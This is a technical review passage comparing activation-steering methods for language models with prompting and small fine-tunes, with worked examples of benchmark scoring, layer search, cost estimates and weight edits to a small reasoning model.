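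Another option is to set a limit on damage in advance. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia and colleagues accept a strength only if more than 28 of 32 answers get a fluency rating of at least 1, then pick the accepted strength that produces the most target behaviour. They added the limit because strong steering often produces broken text that a judge can mistake for the target behaviour, for example by rating nonsense as hallucination. The limit covers only fluency, so a fluent answer that ignores the question still passes.

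Curves of average ratings can be misleading too. Suppose half the answers get 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, and the other half get the reverse. Both averages are 1, but every answer has an overall score of 0. If every answer instead got 1 on both scales and 2 for fluency, the averages would be the same but the overall score would be 1.2. The overall score is therefore worth plotting against strength as well.

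One proposed reason for the damage is that a large push takes activations outside their usual range. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a LessWrong post, describes this criticism and an alternative called spherical steering, which rotates the activation towards the concept without changing its length. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the push is perpendicular to it:

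| Length of the push | Length after adding | Angle turned | Share of the new length from the original activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112 | 27° | 89% |
| 100 | 141 | 45° | 71% |
| 200 | 224 | 63° | 45% |

Most current models rescale activations before each layer, so after a push of 200, the next layer would receive the original content at 45% of its former strength. Rotation by 63 degrees weakens the original content just as much, so keeping the length constant can't prevent this loss. The post reports that rotation, with some additional tricks, steers better on several benchmarks, but notes that the work behind those results didn't establish whether the length has to stay exactly the same.

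### One trained vector, four behaviours

Hewitt shows that increasing the strength of a trained vector can change which behaviour it produces, whereas we have assumed so far that it gives more of the same behaviour. He trained one vector that steers for four different tasks, each at its own strength. At each of these strengths, the vector steers for only the matching task.

He challenges an idea that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, calls "intensity as scaling", meaning that a model represents a stronger feature by a longer vector in the same direction. If that always held, increasing the steering strength would only intensify a behaviour.

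Later layers could produce Hewitt's result because they are nonlinear. Let $x$ be the size of the push, and suppose that a later layer combines three units into

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$$

This output is 0 for any push up to 1, rises to 1 at a push of 2, and returns to 0 from 3 onwards. If four such combinations peaked at different strengths and each drove a different behaviour, one direction could produce all four behaviours. This is our illustration of a possible mechanism, and the real one may be different.

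The result means that a trained vector that produces a behaviour at strength factors of 2 and 10 may not produce it at 5, and that a weak effect at 5 doesn't imply a stronger one at 20. A sweep therefore needs closely spaced strengths, and the final choice needs a test at exactly the strength that will be used. A judge that rates only the target concept will also miss any other behaviour that appears during the sweep, because it would give 0 both to a vector that steers for the wrong task and to one that does nothing.

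Hewitt built this vector on purpose, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training often produces such directions. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly. Training with sampled strengths, as Wu, Yu and colleagues did, also counteracts the problem, because the loss rewards the same behaviour at every sampled factor. But the highest factors in the test were well above those sampled, so the training doesn't constrain what the vectors do there. Hewitt sees no reason to consider mean-difference vectors more natural than trained ones, but his four-strength experiment used only a trained vector.

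### Re-testing SAE features

The largest published change in a method's AxBench standing came from choosing different features. Jørgensen and Hansen, in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that SAEs had done badly because Neuronpedia's machine-written labels described their features poorly. They instead matched features to tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. They did this for layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B:

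1. For each post, measure the share of its tokens on which a feature is active.
2. Predict that the post has a given tag if that share is above a threshold, trying thresholds from 5% to 95%.
3. Score how well the predictions match the real tags, ignoring tags with fewer than 50 posts.
4. Discard features that seem to have little effect on the model's output.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

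The matching score in step 3 is a version of F1, which combines precision (how many predicted tags are right) with recall (how many real tags the feature finds). For a tag on 1% of posts, this version counts one false positive about ten times as much as ordinary F1 does. If baseball is such a tag, and a feature finds 40 of 100 baseball posts and wrongly flags 10 others, ordinary F1 is 0.53 and this score is 0.33. The score therefore favors features that fire on posts mainly about baseball over those that also fire on passing mentions.

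To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen set the feature's activation to a fixed value $\alpha$ at every token. In terms of the residual stream, this amounts to

$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - z(h))\,w$$

where $z(h)$ is the feature's current activation and $w$ is its direction. With $\alpha = 300$, a token on which the feature is already at 20 gets a push of 280. They tried 20 values of $\alpha$ from 100 to 575 on 20 instructions for each pair, or 400 answers. They then chose $\alpha$ on 15 of the instructions and scored it on the other five, repeating this over different splits to reduce the noise.

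Features for several forums reached about the level of AxBench's LoRA (0.615), compared with 0.165 for the original SAE entry, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums. They held out layer 17 and the other four forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) to check whether the settings carried over.

The paper says that AxBench used one strength for all features, and presents choosing a strength for each feature as a correction. But according to the AxBench paper, the factor is chosen separately for each concept. The README for the benchmark's code says that Wu and colleagues select the best factor on an evaluation set and then score it on a test set. This fits both accounts, so we rely on the AxBench paper's more specific description. Even a shared factor would not have meant a shared strength, because AxBench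 multiplies the factor by each direction's own highest detection score.

The disagreement matters less than it might, because Jørgensen and Hansen ran a control on 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. Poor choice of strength is therefore unlikely to explain the original SAE result. They also compared random features with the ones their procedure had selected, using Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected features still steered better, even without step 4, so some features are evidently easier to steer with than others, whatever the label.

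Several differences limit what the new scores imply for AxBench's ranking:

- The concepts are different. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that the tags are easier targets.
- The procedure keeps only concepts for which it finds a well-matched feature. AxBench asks a method to steer towards a concept on a given list, so it can't skip the hard ones.
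- The SAEs are sparser, with about ten features active per token. Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference, though.
- The paper names the judge as GPT-4o in one passage and GPT-4o-mini in another. AxBench used GPT-4o-mini.

They also took the scores for the mean difference and ReFT-r1 from AxBench and did not run them on the tags. Both methods might also do better on easier concepts. The re-test shows that SAEs contain features that steer about as well as a small fine-tune, but not whether an SAE feature steers better than a mean-difference vector for the same tag. Because the tags are labels, the re-test also loses one advantage of SAEs, which is that they need no labelled examples.

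### Searching fewer layers

Comparing methods at a fixed layer can favour one of them, just as comparing them at a fixed strength can. In AxBench, the choice of layer changed the size of ReFT-r1's lead over the mean difference but not which method did better. However, AxBench tested only two layers per model, and a full search takes a lot of work.

For mean-difference vectors, Hundia and colleagues shorten that search with a measure called the discriminability index, or $d'$. It builds on the finding in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that behaviours with better-separated activations are easier to steer. From the positions $\kappa$ of the training activations on the line through the two class means, they compute

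$$d' = \frac{|\mathrm{mean}(\kappa^{+}) - \mathrm{mean}(\kappa^{-})|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{var}(\kappa^{+}) + \mathrm{var}(\kappa^{-})\right)}}$$

This is the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations. The forward passes used to compute the vectors supply every number in the formula, so ranking the layers takes no further runs of the model.

They tested five behaviours (sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct and preferring small immediate rewards) on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A full search covered 22 layers and five strengths, which took 110 steered runs per behaviour. Testing only the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15 runs, and testing only the top layer took five. The table gives the median share of the full search's improvement that each smaller search recovered.

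| Test | Activation used to build the vector | Top layer | Top three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended answers | Average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended answers | Last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended answers | Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

Each run generated 32 open-ended validation answers, so the three-layer shortcut reduced the total per behaviour from 3,520 to 480. The shortcut still tries all five strengths at each chosen layer.

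In some cases the shortcut did worse than the medians. On multiple-choice hallucination questions, Gemma's accuracy was 32% without steering, 76% with the best of the top three layers and 96% with the full search, so the shortcut recovered 69% of the gain. For survival instinct in Llama's open-ended answers, the shortcut scored 0.50 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the full search scored 0.76. The choice of token mattered as much as the choice of layer. Llama's best hallucination score was 0.98 with activations averaged over the answer and 0.39 with the answer's last token, even after searching every layer.

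We would treat the size of $d'$ with caution, because the same examples are used to build the vector and to measure the separation along it. If the activations were pure noise, spread equally over Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions, 128 examples per class would still give a $d'$ of about $\sqrt{2 \times 3584 / 128} \approx 7.5$. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation must be smaller. Building the vector from half the pairs and measuring $d'$ on the other half would remove the inflation without any extra forward passes.

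Hundia and colleagues studied only the mean difference. A shorter layer search would help trained vectors more, since they need a new training run at each layer. But training may not work best at the layer where activations separate best.

### What a judge with three ratings can resolve

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the number of answers limits how small a difference between methods a benchmark can detect. Suppose 40% of a method's answers score 1.5 overall and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.6. If another method's scores vary as much, we would trust the difference between the two averages only if it exceeded about twice its standard error.

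| Answers per method | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.09 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 |

The first row is AxBench's test for a single concept, which can only distinguish a method that nearly always works from one that nearly always fails. The last row, for 500 concepts with five answers each, is somewhat optimistic because answers for the same concept tend to succeed or fail together. AxBench can therefore rank methods whose averages differ by 0.1 or more, but it can't show which of two similar methods is better for a particular concept. Hundia and colleagues' multiple-choice tests have 50 questions each, so a 0.02 gap in accuracy is one question.

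Selecting the steering strength on only a few prompts also leads to poor choices. Suppose a vector's true average score is 0.6 at one factor and 0.3 at another, and every answer scores either 1.5 or 0. With five prompts and ties broken at random, the worse factor is chosen about one time in four. With 15 prompts, as in Jørgensen and Hansen's splits, it is chosen about one time in nine. These mistakes lower a vector's score more if it works only in a narrow range of strengths, so part of a low AxBench score can come from the difficulty of finding the right strength.

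Scoring more answers doesn't correct a judge's systematic errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that got a concept rating of 0 even though their topic was close to the label or matched it exactly. A concept rating of 0 makes the overall score 0 as well. If the judge wrongly gave zeros to 10% of every method's successful answers, all the averages would fall by 10% and the ranking would stay the same. But suppose two methods should score 0.60 and 0.50, and the judge misses 25% of the first method's successes, perhaps because that method brings in the concept more subtly, and 5% of the second's. The scores would then be 0.45 and 0.475, which reverses the ranking.

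Human checks have found no such reversal so far, but they are small. In Xenos and colleagues' study, people ranked the methods in the same order as the judge. In Jørgensen and Hansen's trial, Danish bachelor students tended to rate some answers more generously than GPT-4o-mini did. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods, but they consider the trial too small to settle the matter. They suggest adding rated examples to the judge's instructions, which currently contain none.

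AxBench's ratings also can't go below 0, so they don't measure opposition to a concept. For behaviours with an opposite, such as survival instinct, Hundia and colleagues had the judge rate answers from −5 to 5, which separates neutral answers from ones that show the opposite behaviour. They used a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, and checked its ratings only by reading examples.

They also tested whether activations could replace the judge. After steering, they ran the finished answer through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the two class means its activations fell on. On multiple-choice questions, the correlation between this measure and the actual answers was 0.92 to 1.00 for three behaviours, but only −0.07 to 0.30 for sycophancy and survival instinct, where $d'$ was low. For open-ended answers, the results varied widely with the behaviour, the model and the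 token used, so the position of an answer's activations is not yet a reliable substitute for reading the answer.

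## When does a prompt or a small fine-tune do as well or better?

On the Gemma-3 models, RePS vectors still score about a quarter of a point below prompting, reaching a little over 80% of its score. That is about the same share as on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The share has therefore stayed roughly constant from 9 to 27 billion parameters, although ReFT-r1's scores had suggested that vectors fall further behind as models grow. This holds only at a well-chosen layer, because RePS reached just 58% of prompting's score at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

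Prompting seems to score about the same no matter who runs the test. Bao and colleagues generated their own steering prompts for Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, compared with 1.075 in AxBench. On other behaviours, though, prompting's lead can disappear or be much larger.

### Broad traits and exact wording

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with vectors on 72 concepts from personality, sentiment and language style, defined at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the levels are sounding enthusiastic, using celebratory emphasis, and including the word "hooray".

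Each concept has 70 training questions, each with a matching and a non-matching answer. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers to 30 test questions from 0 to 4 on how well they expressed the concept, how well they followed the instruction and how fluent they were. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three ratings, averaged over the three domains and over Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
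|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Mean difference | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad traits, both kinds of vector did about as well as a plain prompt, and only the prompt with examples was clearly better. For exact wording, the prompt did much better than either vector. A prompt can specify that "hooray" should appear once, but a vector adds the same push at every token, so it has to make the word likely somewhere in the answer without making it likely everywhere. RePS did ten times as well as the mean difference on exact wording, probably because its loss rewards the model for producing the word itself.

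In the first two columns, the mean difference nearly tied with RePS at both levels, whereas on AxBench RePS scored at least two and a half times as high. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues had a language model write both answers to each question with wording as similar as possible, so the answers differ in little except the concept. AxBench's examples aren't matched in this way. The two tests also use different concepts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of matching. Each average in the table covers only 24 concepts per model, with the steering factor chosen on five validation questions.

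On all three models that Xenos and colleagues tested, their filtered mean-difference vector did worse than prompting on AxBench but better on TruthfulQA, the Big Five personality traits and emotions. They invented the filtering method, and a better prompt might have done as well. But as in the table above, vectors compete best when the target is a general disposition.

Prompts can also shift activations by different amounts at different tokens, while a constant steering vector shifts every token equally. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations at each token. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the prompt shifted some tokens strongly and barely affected others. For example, if a prompt shifts five tokens by 30, 2, 1, 25 and 2, a constant vector with the same average strength shifts each by 12.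 That is less than half the prompt's shift on the first and fourth tokens and six to twelve times its shift on the others.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained interventions that compute a strength for each token from its activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to apply it. One version of the training minimizes the difference between the steered activations and those under the prompt. The interventions compared favourably with prompting on two of the paper's three benchmarks, AxBench and personas. Wu, Yu and colleagues had found no significant gain from learning a strength for each token, so the gain here may come from imitating prompts or from steering every layer at once.

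### Is prompting an unfair baseline?

Prompting has an advantage in these tests because developers train chat models extensively to follow instructions, and a steering prompt is an instruction. A steering vector has to produce the same behaviour with a single direction built from perhaps 72 examples. The comparison therefore arguably measures the developers' training more than the merits of either technique.

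Prompts benefit from the model's instruction-following training, but this doesn't matter to someone choosing a method, because the developers have already done that training and the user only cares about the answers. Wu's *On representation steering* therefore advises researchers to start with a prompt as the baseline. Trained vectors also benefit from instruction-following, because their training answers come from GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to include the concept.

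Prompting is less able to replace steering when the aim is to learn whether a direction represents a concept, since a good prompt doesn't test that, or when the model can't be trusted to follow instructions. According to *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, prompting takes very little effort and works well, but there is no reason to expect it always to work on a misaligned model.

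### Preference-trained vectors in Gemini

A test on Google's Gemini 1.5 models shows how much prompting's advantage can change between versions of a model. In work at Google DeepMind described in 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors with BiPO to improve accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions. They first considered the mean difference, which had worked on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested it didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5.

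They trained on 256 questions. The main alternatives were a prompt containing the same questions with their answers, and a LoRA trained on them. The table gives the gains over the unsteered model, which answered about 75% of questions correctly both before and after an update to Gemini.

| Method | Gain before the update (points) | Gain after the update (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BiPO vector | 16 | 17.6 |
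| Prompt with 256 examples | 4 | 20 |
| LoRA | 17.8 | at least 20 |

The vector worked about as well after the update as before. The gain from the prompt rose fivefold, because the new version of the model learned much better from examples in its context. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the earlier version had been unusually poor at this, which had made their vectors look better than they were.

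Other early successes disappeared. Before the update, a single training step on a single question had raised accuracy by more than 10 points, but afterwards training on one question gave no significant gain. A LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples. An internal client who had strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt now strongly preferred the system prompt. An apparent improvement on a second benchmark came from a labelling error that had reversed the correct answers.

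Turner and Kurzeja call the result largely negative. After the update, the vector reached 92.6% and the prompt 95%, a gap of six answers on the 256-question validation set. That could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that the vector was worse than the prompt. Turner and Kurzeja also realised during the project that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions are of poor quality, so all three methods may have learned patterns in the questions rather than truthfulness. In other comparisons too, a vector's lead over prompting in one model may not hold in the next version of that model.

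### Suppressing a concept

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether their vectors can keep a concept out of an answer. They had a language model rewrite ordinary instructions to elicit the concept. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a system prompt that told the model to avoid the concept. They applied the vectors with negative steering factors and no further training. The score is the usual harmonic mean, but with the concept rating reversed, so an answer without the concept gets a 2 on that rating.

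| Suppression score | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Likelihood vector | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| RePS vector | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Prompting scored highest in every setting. On the 27B model, RePS reached 82% of prompting's score, the same share as for adding a concept, so vectors were no more competitive at suppression in this test. Prompting may also be close to the highest possible score. If the judge compares answers with the rewritten instruction, an answer that leaves out the concept is unlikely to get full marks for following it. An answer rated 1 out of 2 for following the instruction and 2 on the other two ratings scores 1.5.

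The likelihood and RePS vectors scored about the same on the Gemma-2 models, with the likelihood vector ahead by 0.006 to 0.054. On the Gemma-3 models, RePS led by 0.123 and 0.091, about twice the run-to-run noise that Wu, Yu and colleagues saw when steering towards concepts. The second term of the RePS loss trains the model to give the ordinary answer once the direction has been removed. This may explain the lead, although the test subtracted a multiple of the vector instead of removing the direction.

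Wu, Yu and colleagues didn't include the mean difference in their suppression tests. Its result there would be useful, since it is the direction to remove when erasing a concept from the activations.

Vectors do have one clear advantage: they hold up better than system prompts when users try to get the model to ignore its instructions.

### The running cost of a steering prompt

Researchers often justify steering vectors by their low running cost, but a short prompt is cheap too. Wu estimates the extra computation for each generated token as

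$$\text{overhead} = \frac{x\,(2d_k + d_v)}{C\,(2d_k + d_v) + 4H^2}$$

where $x$ is the length of the steering prompt, $C$ is the total length of the context and $H$ is the width of the residual stream. $d_k$ and $d_v$ are the sizes of the keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to look up and read earlier tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Wu sets $H$ to 4,096 and both $d_k$ and $d_v$ to 64.

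His overhead figures are inconsistent. For a context of 16,384 tokens, his text gives 0.0001% for a 50-token prompt and 0.001% for a 400-token prompt, while his table gives 0.008% and 0.06%. His formula, with his own inputs, gives 0.014% and 0.11%. For the 50-token prompt, that is 50 × 192 = 9,600 extra operations on top of about 70 million.

Even these figures are too low, because 64 is the size of the keys in a single attention head. A model this wide would have 64 such heads. Across all of them, attending to one earlier token takes about $2H$ multiplications, $H$ to compare the query with the key and $H$ to read the value. The rest of a standard layer takes about $12H^2$, or three times Wu's figure. The overhead is then

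$$\frac{2Hx}{2HC + 12H^2} = \frac{x}{C + 6H}$$

| Total context | 50 tokens, Wu's formula and inputs | 400 tokens, Wu's formula and inputs | 50 tokens, corrected | 400 tokens, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.014% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 0.11% | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| 16,384 | 0.014% | 0.11% | 0.12% | 1.0% |

Bao and colleagues' steering prompts averaged 93 tokens, which adds about 0.3% overhead in a 4,096-token context. A steering vector adds far less, but few users would notice either. A prompt's memory overhead is larger, because the model stores keys and values for every token in the context. The 93 tokens take up 2.3% of that memory at 4,096 tokens and 0.6% at 16,384. The model also has to process the prompt once, though a server can store the result and reuse it for later requests. Wu's conclusion that a short prompt adds negligible overhead therefore still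 holds after the correction.

Long prompts add much more computation and memory than short ones. Turner and Kurzeja's prompt with 256 examples would be about 15,000 tokens long if each example took 60 tokens. Adding it to a 512-token exchange on the same 7B model would raise the computation per generated token by about 60% and the memory for keys and values about thirtyfold. A vector that scored within a few points of such a prompt could well be the better choice, but so could a LoRA.

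### Vectors and LoRAs of the same size

Ostermann and colleagues note that few studies compare steering with small fine-tunes. For both layers of Gemma-2-2B in Wu, Yu and colleagues' AxBench tests, the RePS vector scored below a LoRA trained with the same loss. On the larger models, the vector scored higher in three of the four settings and slightly lower in the fourth, layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The LoRA had many more parameters and acted on four layers, and Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a more thorough search over settings might raise the LoRA's scores.

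A LoRA adds no computation once it is merged into the model's weights. But a server that uses a different LoRA for each user can't merge them all, and swapping them during generation takes extra computation.

The best-controlled comparison comes from image generation. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image over many steps, and developers improve them with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards images that people like or that show the requested text correctly. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this improvement fixed vectors could reproduce in the original model.

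They froze the original model and added one vector to the output of each block, the same for every prompt and token. The vectors differ only between early and late steps and between the model's two passes, one with the prompt and one without. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, there are 188 vectors with about 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA that RL had trained. They fitted the vectors by gradient descent to match the RL-tuned model's predictions. They also fitted a new LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors, on the same data and for the same number of updates. The mean-difference vectors are the average differences between the tuned and original models' activations.

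| Share of the gain reproduced | Mean difference | Trained vectors | LoRA of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL for human preference | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| RL for rendering text | 22% | 94% | 97% |
| RL for composing objects | 12% | 96% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on six invented people | – | 68–83% | 81–91% |
| Fine-tuning on four other new subjects | – | 73–95% | 94–100% |

For the skills improved by RL, the trained vectors and the LoRA performed statistically indistinguishably, while the mean difference did much worse. On human preference, the mean difference pointed in nearly the right direction but was too short, and rescaling it to the length of the trained vectors recovered more than half of the shortfall. On rendering text, its direction was wrong. When Meral and colleagues removed the component along the mean difference from the trained vectors, the remainder still produced 96% of the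 trained vectors' gain.

The last two rows test supervised fine-tuning on a few pictures of a subject that the model can't draw. Here the vectors captured the coarse appearance of the subject but missed details, such as the painted face of a toy cat. The LoRA kept these details more often. Since it had no more parameters than the vectors, its advantage must come from how it uses them. A LoRA of rank one changes a layer's output by

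$$\Delta W z = b\,(a \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the layer's input at one token and $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors. It is a steering vector $b$ whose strength depends on the input. If $a \cdot z$ is 8 at the tokens for the face and 0 at the background, the LoRA changes only the face. A fixed vector changes both by the same amount, and any distinction between them has to come from what the frozen layers already compute.

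Meral and colleagues suggest that RL mostly steers a model towards things it can already do, which would explain why fixed vectors reproduce so much of its effect. Those must include things the model rarely does. On 146 object-composition prompts that the original model had failed three times, it succeeded on a fourth attempt only 14.9% of the time, yet the vectors still reproduced 97.7% of the gain from RL. How well the vectors fit also depends on what RL changed. In the human-preference model, they reduced the mismatch by 86.5% for RL's actual weight changes, but by only 44% when Meral and colleagues replaced those with random changes of similar effect.

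This evidence is about images, and many vectors acting throughout a model rather than one vector at one layer. For language models, Meral and colleagues cite Sinii and colleagues, who trained steering vectors by RL on a mathematics reward and matched or nearly matched full RL fine-tuning. If the same limit applies to language, a vector should be enough to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which it already knows about. It should do worse at making the model describe a new product correctly, whereas a prompt can state the facts about the product and a LoRA can learn them from examples.

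## Can extraction and training be combined?

A rank-one LoRA learns both a direction and how strongly to steer along it at each token, and either could come from extraction instead of gradient descent. Researchers have also cleaned activations before averaging them, and trained a single network to generate steering vectors for thousands of concepts. These hybrids usually steer better than plain extraction, but few studies compare them with a well-tuned trained vector.

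### An extracted direction with a fitted strength

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

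Takehi and colleagues present this as a language model editing weights directly by reasoning about them. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that it is activation steering. In their account, Astra built a fixed direction from data and pushed the activations along it by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations.

The loop direction $u$ is a mean difference. Astra computed it from four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it, and scaled it to length 1 (Barry, 2026, *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*).

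The strength comes from the model's own weights. Each layer has a component called an MLP, which processes every token separately and ends in a matrix. At each token, the MLP adds up the columns $w_j$ of this matrix, weighted by its internal activations $z_j$. Astra changed some of the columns at layers 15 and 19:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

At each token, this changes the MLP's output by

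$$-\alpha\Big(\sum_{j \in E} z_j\,(u \cdot w_j)\Big)\,u$$

where $E$ is the set of edited columns. The sum in brackets is the amount that these columns were already adding along the loop direction. An $\alpha$ of 1 cancels it, and a larger $\alpha$ reverses it.

Suppose two edited columns write 0.5 and 0.2 along $u$ per unit of activation. On a looping token with activations of 4 and 5, they write 2 + 1 = 3 towards looping. With $\alpha = 6$, the edit adds −18, for a total of −15. On a productive token with activations of 0.2 and 0.5, they write 0.2, which the edit changes to −1. The push away from looping is fifteen times as strong on the looping token.

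Astra found the direction in about 15 minutes, then spent about 8 hours tuning its strength. Accuracy on training problems rose from about 9% to 33% when it edited every column at $\alpha = 1$, and to 48% at $\alpha = 3$. A random direction gave 12.5%. The final version, which edited only 64 columns per layer at $\alpha = 6$, reached 55%.

Barry replaced the search for the strength with a linear program, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. The program finds a vector $v$ whose dot product with the MLP's activations sets the push. The push away from looping must reach a minimum size on tokens deep inside a loop and stay close to zero on productive tokens. Among the vectors that come closest to meeting these conditions, the program selects one with small entries, and most entries turn out to be exactly zero. It fits only recorded activations, so it needs no backpropagation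 through the language model.

Barry tried the program with Astra's direction and with one taken from Qwen's own outputs. To get the second direction, Barry used a simple repetition detector to label tokens as looping or productive, then took the difference between the average activations of the two groups. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

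| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's outputs | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

With Astra's direction, the linear program did as well as Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights. Each solve took about a minute.

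Wang and colleagues kept the extracted direction fixed and trained only a "sensing vector," which sets the steering strength at each token. This made the edit more effective than Astra's version, and it is the clearest case of combining extraction with training. ReFT-r1 also varies the strength with the input during training, but it learns the direction too.

Wang and colleagues also found that short synthetic texts were a substantially better source for the direction than Qwen's real outputs. In Barry's results, the direction from synthetic texts also did better on the two mathematics tests, but the differences are small. The 3.9-point gap on MATH-500 is about 20 problems out of 500 and could be chance. The 4.2-point gap on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems is about 2.3 standard errors. On IFEval, the direction from real outputs did slightly better. Barry refitted the strength for each direction,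 which may have made up for some of the weakness of the direction from real outputs.

Synthetic texts may work better because looping comes late in Qwen's real outputs and productive reasoning comes early, so subtracting the averages also picks up whatever changes with position or length. Astra's pairs contain the same reasoning with and without the loop, so most of these differences should cancel.

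### Against gradient training on the same task

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) compares Astra's edit with gradient training. Syed fine-tuned the 140 to 139,750 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers to training problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5% after 2 to 9 minutes of training on one GPU. Fifty training examples were enough. Fine-tuning 1,398 weights at random positions gave 16.3%.

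(The unedited model finished its reasoning on only one or two of the 500 problems at this limit. The 15.4% must therefore include answers that appear in unfinished reasoning, and is not comparable with the 7.9% above.)

The training turned out to produce steering vectors. The gradient concentrated the changes on one channel in each of the first three layers, the channel whose value was closest to constant. Suppose such a channel is always about 50. If training adds 0.01 to one of the weights it is multiplied by and −0.02 to another, two of the layer's output values shift by about 0.5 and −1 at every token. Syed confirmed that adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to these channels.

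Syed then ran both kinds of edit under Takehi and colleagues' settings, including a limit of 32,768 tokens. The scores count only answers that are finished and correct.

| Edit | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 6.7% | 52.1% |
| Gradient-trained edit | 39.5% | 45.6–45.7% |
| Gradient-trained edit at half strength | – | 46.7% |
| Astra's edit plus the trained one at half strength | – | 62.2% |

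The trained edit was better at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, and Astra's was better at the longest limit. The two edits combined scored 10 points more than Astra's alone and used half as many tokens. Three groups have measured Astra's edit on MATH-500 and got 48.1%, 50.9% and 52.1%, a spread of 4 points, so the 10-point gain is well outside the noise.

The two edits must therefore fix partly different problems. Astra's direction counteracts looping. The trained edit was fitted to correct answers, so it may also have made the model finish sooner, which would explain its lead at short token limits. Syed's combination adds the results of two separate methods, whereas Wang and colleagues trained one part of a single edit. Testing both at the same token limits would show whether it is worth training the direction as well.

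All of this evidence comes from one small model with an unusual fault, a tendency to loop. Takehi and colleagues also tried Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and Astra couldn't meaningfully improve its mathematics. As Barry summarizes their view, an edit can remove an obstacle that hides an ability but can't add an ability the model lacks. Meral and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about steering vectors and RL in image models.

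### Extraction from denoised activations

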